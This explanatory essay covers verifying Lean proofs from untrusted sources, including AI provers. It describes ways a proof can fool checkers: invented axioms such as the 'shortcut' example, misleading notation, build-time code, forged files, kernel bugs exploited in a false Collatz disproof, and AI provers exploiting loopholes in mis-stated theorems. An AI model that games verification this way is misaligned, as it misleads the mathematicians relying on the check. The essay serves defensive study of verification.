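Most proofs build on Mathlib, the library that Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017, rather than starting from the definition of the natural numbers. According to Hales, by October 2026 Mathlib had nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. In May, de Moura had put it at over 270,000 theorems and 2.2 million lines.

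Someone who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for example, can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the library covers most of undergraduate mathematics, much of graduate mathematics and some research topics. De Moura says it needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover all of modern research mathematics, though a hard definition may require a lot of groundwork.

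Definitions matter more than their number suggests, because the kernel can't tell whether a definition means what its name implies. Lean's home page defines prime numbers like this:

```lean
def IsPrime (n : Nat) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n
```

In words, n is greater than 1, and no number k between 1 and n divides it. If the author had forgotten the condition `1 < n`, the kernel would still have accepted the definition, and 0 and 1 would count as prime. The theorem that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor would still be true, but trivial, because 1 divides every number.

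Mathlib relies on people to catch such mistakes. Contributors propose changes on GitHub, where others can comment on them, and a maintainer has to approve each change before it enters the library. Reviewers check whether a definition is correct and general enough, and whether it fits with the rest of the library. They also usually expect a new definition to come with basic theorems about it, which serve as tests. For example, if a definition of prime numbers included 1, nobody could prove that numbers factor into primes in only one way, because 6 would be both 2 · 3 and 1 · 2 · 3.

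Mathlib checks proofs automatically. Every proposed change has to compile with the rest of the library, and an independent checker called Nanoda rechecks the library daily. *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?* (Hanson, 2026) quotes the list of axioms that the daily check permits. The list includes `Lean.trustCompiler`, but the check would still expose a proof that used `native_decide`.

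Using a definition in later work tests it further, because a mistake is likely to show up when someone can't prove a theorem that should be true. This protects widely used definitions most. A definition that an AI system writes for a single proof has usually had neither a careful review nor years of use.

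## Checking proofs from an untrusted source, and errors in the checkers

A Lean file is a program that runs while Lean compiles it. Tactics are ordinary code, so they can read and write files, start other programs and change data in the running Lean process. This rarely matters to mathematicians who check their own work, but it does matter when a Lean project comes from a stranger, or from an AI agent that was rewarded during training for anything that passed the check.

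Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors want a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which contain code meant to mislead the user, exploit bugs or take over the computer. The guide treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution, because a prover can find a bug by accident, as DeepSeek's did.

### Why a clean build is not enough

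A Lean project can build without errors even if the proof of its main theorem is wrong, because the build may not compile the file that contains the theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who claim to have a Lean proof, includes the question of whether the build compiles that file.

A file can also assume what it should prove. This invented example "proves" Fermat's Last Theorem:

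```lean
axiom shortcut (P : Prop) : P

theorem fermat : ∀ x y z n : Nat,
    0 < x → 0 < y → 0 < z → 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n :=
  shortcut _
```

The first line declares, as an axiom, that every statement is true. Lean accepts the file and the theorem gets its blue check marks. Only `#print axioms fermat` reveals the trick, by listing `shortcut` among the axioms the proof uses.

A list of the axioms a proof uses doesn't reveal misleading notation. Lean lets users define their own notation, so a file could make the usual symbol for the real numbers stand for the natural numbers. The theorem would then appear to be about real numbers, while the kernel checked an easier one. Type classes, which determine what kind of addition a plus sign stands for, can mislead readers in the same way.

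Code that runs during the build can do more damage, because it can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. A program called lean4checker catches this by running the proofs that Lean saved during the build through the kernel again. But it assumes the saved files are correctly formatted, so an attacker could get past it with a forged file. If the malicious code has taken over the computer, it could also alter lean4checker, so no later check on that machine would be reliable.

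Each check in Lean's guide catches more than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks | finds gaps in this proof and errors by buggy tactics | gaps in other proofs that this one uses, invented axioms |
| `#print axioms` | finds those gaps and axioms | theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| lean4checker | runs the saved proofs through the kernel again | forged files, altered notation, code that takes over the computer |
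| comparator with an external checker | isolates the build and compares the theorem with a trusted statement | a trusted statement that is itself wrong, a bug in the sandbox, bugs that fool every checker used |

### How comparator checks a proof

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, wrote comparator for a series of competitions in which AI systems prove theorems. According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the user starts with a trusted file that contains the statement but no proof. For the theorem about 0 + n, it would look like this:

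```lean
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n := by
  sorry
```

The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. A settings file lists the names of the theorems to check and the axioms that a proof may use, normally the three standard ones. Comparator then works through six steps:

1. It builds the trusted file in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Here the build can read every file, but it can write to little more than the project's build folder.
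2. It exports the result as a list of definitions, theorems and proof terms. The exporter runs in an even stricter sandbox and can't write to the project.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares the two exports. The theorem must have the same statement in both, and so must every definition that the statement uses.
5. It rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that is not on the list.
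6. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel. Users can also have it checked by nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

The comparison in step 4 covers definitions because two theorems can match letter for letter and still mean different things if the definitions they use differ. For example, comparator would reject a solution whose definition of `IsPrime` left out the trusted version's condition `1 < n`.

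Exporting the proof matters as much as the sandbox. Lean's saved files are risky to open because Lean maps them straight into memory and follows the addresses inside them. An exported proof is just data, so none of the solution's own code runs during the last three steps.

Comparator can also handle challenges that ask for an object as well as a proof, such as a number and a proof that it is greater than 37. The trusted file leaves the object's definition open, and the solution fills it in. This makes cheating easier. For example, a challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by leaving open a statement that must be equivalent to it. The expected answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver could put in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation tells users to have every such answer checked separately,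 possibly by a person.

### What comparator takes for granted

If comparator accepts a solution, its documentation guarantees that the theorem matches the trusted statement, uses only permitted axioms and has passed the kernel. The guarantee depends on six assumptions:

- The user controls or trusts everything that the trusted file imports, as well as the project's build settings.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution, or any other hostile file, in the same place. Such a build could have replaced the trusted statement with an easier one.
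- The user has installed the sandbox program, landrun, and the exporter, lean4export.
- The sandbox works, and the solution doesn't exploit a bug to escape from it.
- Lean's kernel is correct or, if the user has switched on nanoda, at least one of the two checkers is.
- The user doesn't run comparator with administrator rights.

Lean's guide adds that Lean's logic must be sound, comparator must work correctly, and the trusted statement must mean what the user thinks it means.

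People are probably most likely to violate the second assumption, because it is natural to build a new Lean project to see whether it works. If someone builds a hostile project and then runs comparator on the same machine, comparator's result may be meaningless.

The fourth assumption adds the operating system and the hardware to the trusted base. Landrun has a known vulnerability, and until Linux 7.1 fixes it, users have to start comparator with a longer command that blocks the attack. Lean's kernel may be small enough to audit completely, as de Moura argues, but nobody can audit all of Linux. Users who don't want to rely on the sandbox can use a copy of the solution compiled elsewhere, which comparator won't rebuild.

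The assumption about the two checkers failed in July 2026.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. But the proof was invalid and exploited unrelated bugs in the two checkers.

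According to De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of `False` on 28 July and reported it to Lean's developers. They proposed a fix within an hour and released it the same day in version 4.32.2, after Breitner had reviewed it and suggested improvements. The bug was unrelated to the Collatz conjecture, and a proof of `False` can be used to "prove" any statement.

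The fault was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. In this harmless example, each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The type is nested because `Tree` appears inside another inductive type, `List`. The kernel replaces `List Tree` with a temporary helper type, defined together with `Tree`, and checks that instead. Some types take an argument, called a phantom parameter, that none of their constructors mention. This argument disappeared when the kernel made the helper type, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could therefore put an expression there that breaks the typing rules and use it to prove `False`.

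People who write ordinary Lean wouldn't have run into this bug, because the elaborator also checks these arguments and reports an error. Kumar's code had to bypass the elaborator and send the definition directly to the kernel. Comparator did not protect against the bug, because the export preserves the faulty definition and the same kernel then checks it.

Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. In Lean, a projection is an expression that takes one component out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. Each projection names the structure's type, and nanoda didn't verify that name. In Kumar's code, the argument that Lean's kernel skipped contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

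Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, and the bug was already fixed when Kumar published his code. The latest version of nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof on the first day. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

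De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs. He also concludes that users need current versions of both checkers, and stresses that the bug was in the program, not in Lean's logic.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote a post on his blog, Machine Logic, called *Why is it all in the kernel?* He acknowledged that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, but questioned how much Lean's kernel does. Isabelle's usual logic leaves inductive types out of the kernel. Code outside the kernel constructs them from simpler definitions and proves that they have the right properties, so a mistake in that code leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, so a mistake there could let a false theorem through.

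Breitner agrees that the kernel's bookkeeping for nested types is complicated enough to make bugs likely, although he finds the theory behind it plausible. In August he released a tool that constructs Lean's inductive types from a few basic ones, such as equality and the natural numbers, and proves the rules for computing with the constructed types. This is close to Isabelle's approach, and it suggests that Lean could do without much of the complicated code in its kernel.

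### Other faults found in 2026

Lean's kernel had a good record before 2026. Carneiro (2024) noted in *Lean4Lean* that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its whole release history. Breitner writes that very few such bugs turned up in Lean for many years, until AI models became very good at finding them. In the summer of 2026, there was a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

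One of them came to light days before the Collatz episode. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1, Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. The fix came out on 22 July. The attack had to run in the same process as the kernel, where malicious code already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted. Comparator was safe from the attack because it runs the final check separately from the solution's code.

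After the Collatz episode, Lean's developers went on to fix further bugs and add checks to the kernel. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, cover both July fixes and the later work. The table lists the faults that the notes describe as soundness bugs or issues, along with one that the security company Trail of Bits published in September:

| Fault | Where it was | Could it fool comparator with Lean's kernel alone? |
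|---|---|---|
| Certain definitions could refer to variables that didn't exist (Hulin's bug) | kernel | no |
| An argument in nested types went unchecked (Collatz) | kernel | yes |
| The kernel failed to recognise that some types could be statements | kernel | yes |
| A user's names could clash with the kernel's own names for helper types | kernel | no |
| A fault in the system that divides Lean code into modules | module system | no |
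| A text function gave different results in compiled code | compiled library code | no, the axiom check rejects it |

If the kernel has a bug, the list of axioms can look normal even though the proof is wrong. The fault in the text function was different, because the function's compiled version did not match its definition in Lean's logic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 for code review. The function cuts a piece out of a text. When the starting position was far beyond the end of the text, the definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both results could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, which is a contradiction.

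With this contradiction, the company produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that got blue check marks in Lean 4.33.1. But because the proof used `native_decide`, `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom for the compiled computation. External checkers can't check such proofs because they lack access to Lean's compiler. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error in about three hours and the disagreement between the two versions in five days.

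The bugs found in 2026 may be older, since a search by capable AI models can find faults that had long been there. The earlier clean record may partly reflect how few people had looked, and most of those who looked probably had little reason to write the strange definitions that these attacks need. The record was good evidence about ordinary proofs but much weaker evidence about proofs written to deceive the checker.

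### Independent checkers and shared tests

Someone who doesn't want to rely on one kernel can export a proof and check it with others. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, gives the usual argument for doing so, which is that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

How likely a second checker is to share a bug with the first depends on where the second one came from. Lean4lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean, was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it derives directly from the official C++ kernel and so probably shares some of its bugs. Both had the Collatz bug. Nanoda's developer took a different approach, and his checker didn't have that bug.

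The Lean Kernel Arena compares checkers on the same set of exported files. Breitner (2026) counted five checkers in February. By late November there were 36, written in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The tests include 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker can also decline a test, and crashes and timeouts count as declining.

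The Lean Kernel Arena can turn a bug found in one checker into a test for all the others. The Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, for example, comes from the Collatz bug. It is an invalid proof that version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts and the current version rejects. Of the 36 checkers in November, only metalean-fast still accepted it, and its developers can fix that before somebody relies on the program.

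Here are some of the November results:

| Checker | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| official kernel | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| nano-lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 63 seconds |
| nanoda | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 minutes |
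| con-leche | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 17.0 minutes |

The times are processor times, which the Arena calculates from instruction counts to make the comparison fair. Nanoda's perfect score on invalid proofs may include failures that weren't rejections. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the Arena can't distinguish a rejection from a failure for another reason, and counts both as rejections.

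Lean4lean wrongly rejects seven valid files in the suite, including one of the largest, a proof with "navier-stokes-euler" in its name. If every checker has to accept a proof, adding a checker makes wrong proofs less likely to pass but valid ones more likely to be rejected. A false reject is usually better than a false accept, because someone can investigate a disagreement between checkers, but nobody investigates a wrong proof that they all accept.

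A perfect score in the Arena doesn't guarantee that a checker will reject every invalid proof. In February, Breitner described the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda as passing all the tests there, though not all at the same time. Five months later, two of them wrongly accepted the same file. The tests are mostly hand-made examples of known or suspected mistakes, so a checker's score doesn't bound its failure rate on proofs designed to exploit mistakes nobody has thought of.

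### Checkers with proofs of their own correctness

To rule out further bugs in a checker, somebody has to prove that it never accepts a wrong proof, because testing can't show that. *Lean4Lean* points out that Lean is well suited to this because it is designed for both programming and proving, so people can write a checker in Lean and prove theorems about it in Lean too. Carneiro has worked for years on a proof that the checker lean4lean is correct. In December, Breitner had heard only rumours that an AI system had completed the theory missing from that proof, and nobody had published it.

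This seemed likely to take too long, so on 30 July, two days after the fix for the Collatz bug, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory. When it replaced one expression with another, for example, it would also have to prove that both stood for the same set. Such a checker could still have bugs, but it couldn't accept a proof without producing a second proof in a simpler system. After a few weeks, the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner gave up on it because the extra work made it too slow.

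He then wrote con-leche, a checker in Lean that comes with a proof of its own correctness. A related checker, con-ron, is written in Rust. According to a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), both checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. They were among the checkers used on the Riemann hypothesis proof in November. In the Arena, both decline some tests but give no wrong verdicts, and con-leche checks Mathlib in about half the time the official kernel takes.

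A correctness proof of this kind rules out bugs like the two in the Collatz episode if it covers the relevant code, but it depends on assumptions of its own.

The most basic limit is that Lean cannot prove, using only its ordinary logic, that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False` if con-leche accepts everything that logic allows. Such a proof would amount to Lean proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. A correctness proof in Lean must therefore either assume something stronger than Lean's logic, such as the inaccessible cardinals in Carneiro's thesis, or cover only part of what Lean can express. Neither is a serious weakness in practice, because bugs are a much bigger risk than a contradiction in the logic.

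The correctness proof also needs a specification that correctly defines a valid proof. The specification is far shorter than the proofs the checker will have to handle, and many people have reason to read it.

Even with the right specification, the theorem describes source code, but the computer runs a compiled program. Lean's compiler turned con-leche into machine code, and the text function that Trail of Bits investigated shows that compiled Lean code can behave differently from its definition. A similar mismatch in a function that con-leche uses could make the running program accept something the verified version would reject. A proof about con-ron needs an accurate description of how Rust programs behave, and con-ron's users have to trust Rust's compiler. Both programs also depend on the hardware.

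Some program still has to check con-leche's correctness proof. The Arena's test files include a large export from con-leche, and con-leche accepts it. This is weak evidence on its own, because a broken checker might also accept a wrong proof of its own correctness. The official kernel, nanoda, nano-lean and others also accept the file, which is more reassuring. A kernel bug would undermine con-leche only if its correctness proof happened to depend on that bug. A single error in the proof would be enough for an attacker to benefit, but the proof needs to be checked only once for everyone.

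### How independent two checkers are

If bugs in two checkers were independent, the chance of getting past both would be the product of the chances for each. Suppose an AI system searching for bugs has a 20% chance of finding a usable one in any given checker. With two checkers, it would then find one in both 4% of the time. With five, it would find one in all of them 0.03% of the time.

But the chances depend on which model is searching. Suppose instead that half of all searches use a weak model that never finds anything, and half use a strong one that finds a bug in any given checker 40% of the time. The average for each checker is still 20%. But the chance of finding bugs in both of two checkers is now half of 40% × 40%, or 8%, and the chance for all five is about 0.5%, which is 16 times as high as before. The strong model can find bugs in both checkers even if the bugs are unrelated,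 as they were in the Collatz case. It can also read nanoda and Lean's kernel side by side, since the source code of both is public.

These numbers overstate the danger in one respect, because both checkers have to accept the same file. The trick that fools one must not trigger an error in the other. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2, one file could fool both in July because Lean's kernel ignored one argument completely, so the attacker could fill it with whatever would fool the other checker. A bug that requires an expression of a particular form may be much harder to combine with another.

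Checkers can also fail together because their programmers got the same thing wrong. In the Arena, nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accept the same one, a test called rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested. Judging by their names, two pairs among the six are closely related, so about four separate projects probably made the same mistake, which again involves nested types. Some parts of Lean's logic are evidently easy to get wrong in any programming language. AI could become another common cause if several programmers use the same model to help write their checkers and it gets a rule wrong in the same way each time.

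The number of checkers is therefore a poor measure of safety. Using the official kernel with lean4lean would have missed the Collatz bug, while using it with an up-to-date nanoda would have caught it. It is better to combine checkers that differ in origin and method, and to include one with a correctness proof, because a bug in that checker would have to come from an error in its assumptions rather than from somewhere in thousands of lines of code.

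Anyone can also recheck an exported proof later. The author of a malicious proof, human or AI, can look for bugs only in the checkers that exist when the proof is written. Kumar's disproof passed two checkers in July but fails on the current versions of both. Anyone who relies on a large machine-written proof should therefore keep the export and recheck it whenever someone fixes a soundness bug or releases a new checker.

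## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but isn't. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Apart from small changes in notation, this is his Lean version:

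```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition names the statement without proving it, so the kernel has no proof to reject.

Most mathematicians who know Lean would notice the missing condition. Even if nobody did, people would probably discover the mistake when they tried to prove the statement and failed. A statement that is easier than intended is more dangerous, because someone can prove it and the proof can pass every check that comparator makes while the theorem people care about remains unproved.

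### Five ways to get a statement wrong

Buzzard's statement lacks a hypothesis, which is a condition that the theorem assumes. Adding hypotheses can also go wrong. If they contradict each other, no object satisfies all of them, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion is. In this invented example, a sequence f repeats every p steps, and the "theorem" is that its shortest period is always 7:

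```lean
theorem always_seven (f : Nat → Nat) (p : Nat) (hp : 0 < p)
    (h : ∀ n, f (n + p) = f n)
    (hmin : ∀ q, q < p → ¬ ∀ n, f (n + q) = f n) : p = 7 :=
  (hmin 0 hp fun _ => rfl).elim
```

The hypothesis `hmin` is meant to make p the shortest period by requiring that no smaller number q is a period. But q can be 0, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps. No sequence meets the condition, so the one-line proof is valid. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports a similar impossible condition in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers.

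Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. A Lean function has to return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib needs a result for division by zero, and the result is 0. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 too. These conventions don't cause contradictions, because rules such as x / x = 1 come with the condition that x is not 0. But they make some strange statements provable:

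```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
example (a b : ℕ) : 0 ≤ a - b := Nat.zero_le _
```

In ordinary mathematics, no number has 0 as its reciprocal, and a − b is negative whenever b is larger than a.

A statement can look perfect and still depend on a wrong definition. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Whether an odd perfect number exists is a very old question, which the following code appears to settle:

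```lean
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ IsPerfect n :=
  ⟨1, odd_one, by simp [IsPerfect]⟩
```

The definition adds up all the divisors of n, including n itself, so only 0 and 1 count as perfect (in Mathlib, 0 has an empty list of divisors). This makes 1 an odd perfect number. Someone who read only the theorem, without the definition, would find nothing wrong with it.

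Finally, the Lean theorem may be correct but weaker than the one in the paper. Suppose a paper proves that for every n there is a prime larger than n, and comes with this code:

```lean
example : ∃ p : ℕ, 100 < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := ⟨101, by norm_num⟩
```

The code proves the claim only for n = 100. A formal statement can differ from the intended claim by a single letter. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, pointed out that a problem in an OpenAI announcement had an f in place of a g. Stanislas Polu of OpenAI replied that the proof was still valid for the statement shown, but that the slip had made a fairly challenging problem trivial.

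### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Less than half of the work came with Lean code, though the counts differ. Buzzard writes that around 45% of the manuscripts had some, but later in the same post gives the number as 290, or 40%. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the repository's own figure as about 42% of the main results. The share may have changed between these counts, since Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI promised to add more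 formalizations. A count of main results also needn't match a count of manuscripts.

Buzzard found that the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't contain even a statement of the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 manuscripts, or 35% of the 722, in which the main theorem at least appears in Lean.

One of the 38 is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript, which Buzzard calls an impressive result but which isn't the conjecture. The corollary's formal statement is in a folder of challenges for comparator, so comparator could correctly accept the proof while the conjecture remained unchecked.

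OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that it published the collection while some formalizations were incomplete. He has no reason to think the other statements are wrong, but for many of them, nobody had yet systematically compared the Lean statement with the paper.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae cites a Scientific American report that outside experts found the error.

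A complete formalization of the faulty argument would have exposed the sign error, because the step after it wouldn't have followed. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of some 430 manuscripts without code, or less than 1%, but hardly anyone can have read them closely in a day, so the true error rate may be much higher. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

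### Correct theorem, different proof

Even if the Lean theorem matches the paper's, the paper's proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so a reader who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

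They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, where some lemmas in the Lean code are weaker than those in the paper. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's written argument, not that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replies in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, because Lean may have checked a different lemma.

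### How many lines a reader has to check

The definition of a perfect number above takes one line, but in research mathematics a short statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. To find them, a reader looks up each term in the statement, then the terms used in its definition, and continues until the only terms left are defined in Mathlib, where people have reviewed the definitions. The reader can skip lemmas that appear only in proofs, because the kernel checks them.

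One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The list has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. According to Buzzard, the file with the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from that library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, so their definitions are among the 5,600 lines. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

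Just stating the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, takes even more code. A proposed version for Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary concepts. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 14 hours for the classification's definitions and 25 for the Hodge conjecture's. These estimates are probably low, because the reviewer would have to compare each definition with the literature and would need to know both the subject and Lean.

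This is still a large saving for the classification, because a reader can skip about 98% of the imported code.

### Whether a proof is evidence for its definitions

Buzzard writes that the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. This is a good argument against many mistakes, even though it sounds circular. Suppose someone had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, so that the list contained a different group instead. The real group would still be finite and simple but would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it.

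The argument fails for mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove. If the definition of one of the infinite families were so broad that it included every finite simple group, the classification would follow immediately. The same would happen if the definition of "simple" were so strict that hardly any group satisfied it. So a proof is strong evidence that the statement isn't too strong, but it is no evidence that the statement isn't too weak.

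The length of the proof also gives some evidence about whether the formal statement says what was claimed. Provers usually exploit a loophole in a few lines, as in the odd perfect number example, while mathematicians needed thousands of pages to prove the classification. A loophole is less likely if Axiom's proof follows the same route and uses the definitions as the literature does. But the statement could still contain a loophole that the system missed, because a system translating a long published proof has no need to look for a shortcut.

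The Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture has less support. Until someone proves or disproves it, the only evidence that those 10,000 lines are correct comes from reading them and proving simpler facts about them.

### Error rates in formal benchmarks

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* used automatic checkers to look for faults in five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. Some of the checkers flag suspicious patterns, such as a division without a condition that the divisor isn't 0. These warnings are often harmless. Others produce a proof of the fault, for instance a counterexample to the statement. Here are the proven faults in some of the sets:

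| Benchmark | Problems | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 1 |
| miniF2F, each of two corrected versions | 488 | 8 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 1 |

ProverBench stands out because 199 of its findings concern axioms or gaps in the problem files, which a prover might be able to cite instead of proving anything. The other numbers are low partly because a program can't tell whether a statement matches its source. A statement of the wrong theorem still passes if it is provable and its hypotheses are consistent.

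The two versions of miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, still had eight proven faults each after people had corrected them. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes the corrections, which also address a fault that no automatic checker would find. Many of the original problems are multiple-choice questions, but their Lean statements contain the right answer and require only a proof of it. One corrected version includes all the options, so the prover has to choose. The other keeps the easier task and adds the answer to the wording of the problem, so that the wording matches the Lean statement.

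Faulty statements can lower a prover's score as well as raise it. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with proven faults, because the statements were unprovable. After the statements were corrected by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements in ProofNet that were too weak lowered the scores.

The best estimate of how often a carefully written statement is wrong comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 formal statements, including 1,642 open problems. People with expertise in both Lean and the subject review every contribution. Even so, contributors have had to fix 291 statements that didn't match their source, and an audit of 100 statements found 14 more or less serious mismatches:

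- Seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard as intended.
- Four were impossible to prove.
- Three were weaker than intended.

The true number could be higher, since the auditors may have missed some. All 100 came from the part of the collection without open problems, so the rate for open problems could differ.

### Why open problems attract technicalities

Even when only three statements in 100 are too weak, a success means less if the real problems are hard, as with passing tests. Suppose a prover attempts 100 statements, of which three are too easy and 93 are provable and at least as hard as intended, and it proves all three easy ones. If it can also prove half of the 93, about 6% of its successes are proofs of the easy statements. If it can prove only 1% of the 93, about 76% are. The harder a problem has been for mathematicians, the more likely it is that a sudden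 proof exploits a mistake in the statement.

Paul Erdős posed over a thousand problems, and several of their Lean statements have contained mistakes. The statement of Problem 480 had the condition m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and the statement of Problem 56 was missing a hypothesis. AI provers helped find both mistakes.

The best-known case is Problem 124, which Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved in late 2025. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the difference until it found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* gives a milder account, in which the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis that the proof never used. Both accounts can be true, because an unused hypothesis does no harm, but the rest of the statement may still have been easier than the question Erdős intended.

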